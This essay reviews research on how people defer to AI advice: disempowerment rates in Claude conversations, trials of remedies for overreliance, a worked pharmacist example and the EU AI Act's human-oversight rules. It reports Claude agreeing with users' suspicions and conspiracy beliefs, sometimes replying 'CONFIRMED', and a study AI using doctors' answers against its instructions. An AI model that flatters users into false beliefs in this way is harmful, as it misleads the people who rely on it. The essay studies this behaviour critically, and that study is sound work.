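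They define people as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Deference alone doesn't count, so a patient who follows her doctor's advice is disempowered only if doing so leads to one of these outcomes. The definition resembles Gerald Dworkin's view of autonomy, but it also covers factual errors, which people can make even when they think for themselves.

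A person's values are rarely clear from a transcript, so Sharma and colleagues mostly rated conversations by their potential to disempower the user, from none to severe. In a severe case, the AI might confirm a user's delusions, or the user might systematically hand over moral judgements to the AI or let it make many decisions across different parts of life. The most common severe problem was the AI's potential to distort a user's beliefs about reality, which they found in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300.

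Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health, and less than 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of all conversations.

The researchers also found signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, there were signs of distorted beliefs, such as users acting on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. In 0.018%, there were signs that users had acted against their own values. Some of these users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them. A typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition." These rates are probably underestimates, because most people who regret following a chatbot's advice have no reason to go back and tell it.

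The classifications are too imprecise for the exact rates to mean much. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, and by this measure a rating of "moderate" matches one of "severe". Severe distortion is so rare that if the model wrongly labelled just 1 conversation in 2,000 as severely distorting, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076%. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise. They also saw only single conversations with one company's chatbot.

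In a separate sample of conversations that users had chosen to rate, users gave higher than average approval to those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment and to those in which they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. They were less approving when there were signs that they had acted against their values, probably because the researchers often recognised such cases by the users' regret. On Dworkin's account, the regretful users did not endorse their deference on reflection. The contented users with false beliefs are harder to classify, since they might not have approved if they had known the truth.

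Moderate and severe cases became more common in this sample between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues couldn't tell whether Claude, its users or the kind of person who leaves ratings had changed.

These tiny percentages are compatible with the high rates at which people follow wrong answers in experiments. Shaw and Nave counted how often people followed a chatbot when it was wrong, while Sharma and colleagues counted troubling conversations among all conversations, including many routine ones about code and recipes. To calculate a comparable rate, Sharma and colleagues would have needed to know how often Claude gave bad advice and what each user did about it.

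They did find that users seldom pushed back in the troubling conversations, which seems to match the laboratory results. For value judgements and actions, though, that finding is partly circular, because a user who kept making her own decisions would not have met the definition. The definition of reality distortion depends mainly on what the AI wrote, so it gives a fairer test, and users rarely questioned what Claude told them there either. But most often the user brought a suspicion or a grand idea and Claude agreed with it, sometimes with the word "CONFIRMED". Claude seldom invented the false belief itself. A man who already believes that his colleagues are spying on him is not deferring when he accepts Claude's agreement. Experiments in which the AI contradicts people can't measure this kind of influence, which makes people surer of what they already thought.

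## Tests of ways to keep people's own judgement in play

Doctors, officials and puzzle-solvers have followed bad advice that they could have recognised as wrong. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making people answer before seeing the advice, slowing them down, showing them the AI's confidence or reasons, and having the AI ask questions. Judging how well a remedy works requires measuring both how much less often people follow wrong advice and how much more often they reject right advice. Many trials report only one of these measures, or an overall score that combines them.

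The results so far are mixed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments. Interventions improved people's use of advice in seven, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 experiments tested lay people or crowd-workers, often on tasks unrelated to their own work.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Writing down an answer before hearing other people's cut errors by three quarters in Deutsch and Gerard's face-to-face line experiment. When the adviser is an AI, answering first makes people look at the problem themselves and gives them something to compare the advice with. It may also make them stick to a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people disagreed with an AI in 206 cases. Their odds of adopting the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point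 of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale, after allowing for whether the person or the AI was right. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes that accountants commit to an answer before seeing the AI's, but calls the procedure's effect on harmful reliance "an open behavioral question".

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it helps doctors to work through a case before consulting an AI. Of the 70 American doctors in the study, 43 worked through each case alone, then pasted their answers into a customised GPT-4, which gave its own assessment and summarised where it and the doctor agreed and disagreed. The other 27 could use the AI from the start. Those who answered first scored 82% and the others 85%, a gap that could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, the doctors who had the AI from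 the start scored 8.9 percentage points higher (p = 0.026).

The AI alone did at least as well as either group of doctors using it, so anything that moved doctors towards its answers would tend to raise their scores. A trial with errors planted in the AI's answers might have favoured having doctors answer first. The AI also saw the doctors' answers before giving its own, and it appeared from the transcripts to draw on them despite instructions to work independently. A doctor who answers first and then shows the AI her answer may therefore get a second opinion that partly repeats her own.

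A stricter design keeps the AI from influencing anyone's judgement. A person and an AI judge each case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has not seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) simulated this procedure in *Beyond AI advice*, using more than 41,000 decisions from ten datasets on subjects from skin cancer to fake videos. The procedure was right about 4.5 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice in the usual way.

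The procedure did better because it accepted more of the AI's right answers, even though it caught fewer of the wrong ones. When people first disagreed with the AI and then saw its advice, they adopted its right answers 34% of the time and rejected its wrong ones 80% of the time. The tiebreakers sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and against it 47% of the time when it was wrong. Some of the gain also comes from getting a second opinion, which the procedure needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset.

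People who have already answered aren't always hard to sway, despite the 80% figure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people who estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples gave the AI's figure nearly as much weight as their own earlier estimate.

### Making people stop and think

Cognitive forcing functions are designs that interrupt quick acceptance. They come from medicine and aviation, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" makes a professional pause before acting. Buçinca and colleagues applied them to AI advice in a 2021 experiment. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), that experiment found that having people consider why a suggestion might be wrong reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but people tended to find the most effective designs frustrating.

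Later results have been less encouraging. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three such designs failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations when 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. This was particularly true of participants who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Delay seems to help only in moderation. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) describes earlier work in which people skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) cites an experiment in which early access to AI helped people think critically under time pressure, but could make their work worse when they had enough time.

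The most informative trial reports both numbers. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, recruited 400 Americans to answer two hard questions from a law-school admission test, each with five options, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars. Everyone answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again, with a small bonus for accuracy. One group saw a plain answer with an explanation. Another saw the same text with a reminder to verify it, and a third saw it with the model's less certain words highlighted. For the last group, the advice argued for an answer without stating it. These are the results for the law-school questions, among cases where people had first disagreed with the AI:

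| Form of the advice | Followed wrong advice | Rejected right advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 56% | 34% |
| With a disclaimer | 44% | 29% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 38% | 48% |
| Answer implied | 37% | 42% |

People who saw the plain answer had also committed to an answer first, yet they followed 66% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, so committing first had not made them good at telling the two apart. Highlighting and implied answers significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people reject more right advice, but those increases were within the margin of error.

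The trade-off was clearer with the bean jars, where people given the implied answer had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Some apparently decided the advice wasn't worth that effort. The share who moved towards bad advice at all fell from 85% to 57%, but the share who moved towards good advice also fell, from 91% to 67%.

Only the disclaimer improved both numbers, and only on the law-school questions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, cites this trial as evidence that warnings change "awareness more readily than behavior". That seems too pessimistic for the law-school questions but about right for the beans. However, the disclaimer's success was one borderline result (p = 0.04) among many comparisons, and each person saw the warning only a few times. Bo and colleagues expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes.

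### Showing reasons, sources and confidence

An explanation should help people reject bad advice if it makes the mistake easy to find. *AI Watchdog* reports five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Checking a completed sudoku is easier than solving it, because anyone can look for a repeated digit, but a reader would usually have to know the law to find the flaw in a paragraph on why a contract is valid.

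*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on a chatbot's answers, whether they were right or wrong. Sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones, perhaps because they gave people something outside the chatbot's own text to check. *From model failure to system harm* describes a similar problem with explanations among professionals. In one experiment, a biased AI lowered the accuracy of 457 clinicians by 11.3 percentage points, and explanations based on the images did not significantly protect them.

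Confidence signals improved doctors' scores in at least one trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), Qazi, Ali and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and put serious errors into three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light confidence signal for each case, based on the average rating from three different kinds of AI model. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

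The score covers sound and faulty recommendations together. If all the improvement came from the three faulty cases, it would be about 15 points on those, and it would have to be larger if the signals also made doctors doubt sound advice. Qazi and colleagues suggest that the signals could preserve clinical judgement, but a doctor who obeys a red light may only be deferring to three other AIs instead of ChatGPT. That may still be wise, because the other models can contribute evidence that ChatGPT lacks. By contrast, the highlighting in Bo and colleagues' trial showed how predictable each word was, which is a poor guide to whether the answer is true.

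### Questions, second opinions and training

An AI that only asks questions can't give people a wrong verdict to follow. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (2026) describes how to build one for lessons on climate change. The assistant presses students for evidence, raises objections they have missed and asks them to compare options against stated criteria, but it does not decide for them. The design is promising for the reasons Hills gives for valuing moral understanding.

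The case for asking people questions about an AI's suggestions still rests more on argument than on measured results. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), participants answered AI-generated questions of this kind. Their trust fell and they found the system simpler, but their view of its accuracy hardly changed. Lower trust is an improvement only if people then reject more wrong advice than right advice, which these ratings don't measure.

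A second AI can supply opposing arguments, and Raees and Papangelis list second opinions among the interventions that helped. But its effect depends on whom it agrees with. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), question-answering teams abandoned right answers for wrong advice 1.7% of the time, but this rose above 10% when the AIs agreed on a wrong answer. When one AI supported a team's own wrong answer, the team did not adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. Tsuchiya and Baba's dissenting adviser made people less likely to follow the majority, whether the majority was right or wrong.

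The evidence on training is even more limited. Faulty recommendations misled the doctors in Pakistan despite their training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* therefore shows that the training was not enough, but it can't show whether it helped, because all 44 doctors had received it. A fair test would train a random half of the doctors on examples of the AI's typical errors, then give all of them new cases, some with correct advice and some with wrong advice.

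Such training would also need to cover people's own mistakes. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) cites a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their competence tended to reject advice they should have taken. Teaching them only about the AI's failures could make them reject even more good advice. Prompt feedback on both kinds of mistake seems more promising, since people who received feedback and payment while solving Shaw and Nave's puzzles became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

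### When more independence means more mistakes

In an invented example, a pharmacist decides whether each of 100 prescriptions is safe to combine with the patient's other medicines. An AI labels each one safe or unsafe and is right on 80. Her employer then tries two remedies, one that makes her warier of all advice and one that helps her find the AI's mistakes.

| | No remedy | General wariness | Help finding mistakes |
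|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reliance (right advice followed) | 76 | 68 | 74 |
| Underreliance (right advice rejected) | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Overreliance (wrong advice followed) | 15 | 8 | 8 |
| Sound override (wrong advice rejected) | 5 | 12 | 12 |
| Correct decisions | 81 | 80 | 86 |

General wariness makes her look more independent, since she overrides the AI 24 times instead of nine, but she makes one more mistake than before. The share of wrong advice she follows falls from 75% to 40%, while the share of right advice she rejects rises only from 5% to 15%. Because she gets four times as much right advice as wrong, this means she follows seven fewer pieces of wrong advice and rejects eight more pieces of right advice.

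Let *r* be the AI's accuracy, *c* the cut in the share of wrong advice she follows and *l* the increase in the share of right advice she rejects. With only two possible answers, a remedy raises her accuracy when

(1 − *r*)*c* > *rl*

The cut has to be more than four times the increase at 80% accuracy, more than nine times at 90%, and more than 99 times at 99%. A remedy that helped with a mediocre AI could therefore do harm with a better one, even if people reacted to the remedy in the same way.

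The rule suggests that, on Bo and colleagues' law-school questions, highlighting would raise accuracy only if the AI were right in fewer than 56% of its disagreements with people. For the implied answer, the limit is about 70%. The true limits are lower, because each question had five options, and rejecting the AI's wrong answer doesn't help someone whose own answer is also wrong.

### What could justify the price

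Some mistakes do more harm than others. By being warier of the AI in general, the pharmacist made seven fewer errors of overreliance but eight more of underreliance. If the seven were mostly missed dangerous drug combinations and the eight were mostly needless calls to a doctor, her patients are better off even though her score is lower.

Retained skill could also make up for the accuracy lost to the remedy. Suppose the extra practice keeps her accuracy without the AI five percentage points higher than it would otherwise be. The remedy loses one correct decision per 100 while the AI is working, so it increases the total number of correct decisions only if she has to work without the AI on more than one prescription in six. A pharmacy whose system fails for a day each year would be far below that threshold. It is also unclear whether these remedies preserve skill at all, since the doctors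 in Everett and colleagues' trial took part for an hour and Bo and colleagues' participants for about ten minutes.

Accountability is a weaker reason to have people reject more AI advice than it first appears. Berger and colleagues point out that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer for a decision legally and ethically. But to do that, the pharmacist only needs to have examined the case and be able to explain what she did, and she can do both while agreeing with the AI. Requiring her to record a reason would serve accountability even if it never changed a decision.

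A person's wish to decide for themselves most easily justifies a worse decision when they are the one who bears the consequences. Raz thought that, for some decisions, choosing for oneself matters more than making the best choice, and a patient choosing between treatments could reasonably accept a somewhat worse one on those grounds. The pharmacist can't make the same argument, because her patients would suffer from her mistakes. If she wants to practise judging alone, she could use old cases whose outcomes are known.

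### What Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require human oversight of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk, regardless of how oversight affects accuracy. The people overseeing such a system must be able to remain aware of automation bias and to disregard the system's output.

These rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 according to the law firm Cooley, postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 14. Under the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.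 The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards for high-risk systems were late. By October 2026, only the standard on quality management had come out.

Being able to disregard an AI's output is a weak safeguard. The Spanish police officers could change VioGén's scores but kept 95% of them, and the doctors in Pakistan could ignore ChatGPT or never open it. Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, as those doctors had learned to evaluate AI output critically. An organisation that gives its reviewers a short course and an override button may still not know whether they catch errors.

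### A human reviewer as a safeguard

Berger and colleagues' averages give a rough idea of how many AI errors a reviewer lets through. The AI was wrong in 23 of 100 typical cases. In about 10 of these, the person had made the same mistake on their own. In the other 13, the person disagreed with the AI but switched to its wrong answer in about three, so about 13 of the 23 errors got through. Only about seven would have got through if the person's errors had been independent of the AI's and the person had never switched to a wrong answer.

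The reviewer also wrongly overruled the AI in about 14 cases, more than the 10 errors they corrected, so the AI would have done slightly better alone. These are rounded averages across very different tasks, and in some of the datasets people advised by the AI did beat it. But advised people also did worse than the AI alone in a trial where the AI was far more accurate than unaided doctors. In the *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors had the right diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with it, compared with 77.1% for GPT-5 alone. The AI rarely led doctors to abandon a right answer, so most of the shortfall probably came from good suggestions they didn't take.

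Making reviewers less deferential could have prevented only about three of the 13 errors that remained in Berger and colleagues' averages. Catching the other 10, which the reviewers shared with the AI, would take a reviewer who knows something the AI doesn't, like the hotline workers in Pennsylvania who had heard the call. A reviewer who reads the same file as the AI, in less time, is unlikely to notice what it got wrong.

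Reviewers can still do well under good conditions. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians gave their own answers before seeing the AI's diagnosis. After seeing it, they corrected 384 of their mistakes and changed only 46 right answers to wrong ones. *From model failure to system harm* cites work arguing that having a clinician present isn't enough unless they have the knowledge to judge the output, the time to think about it and the authority to act. A hospital could check whether its reviewers have these by slipping old cases with known answers into their work, some with right advice and some with wrong, and counting how often each reviewer follows each kind of advice.
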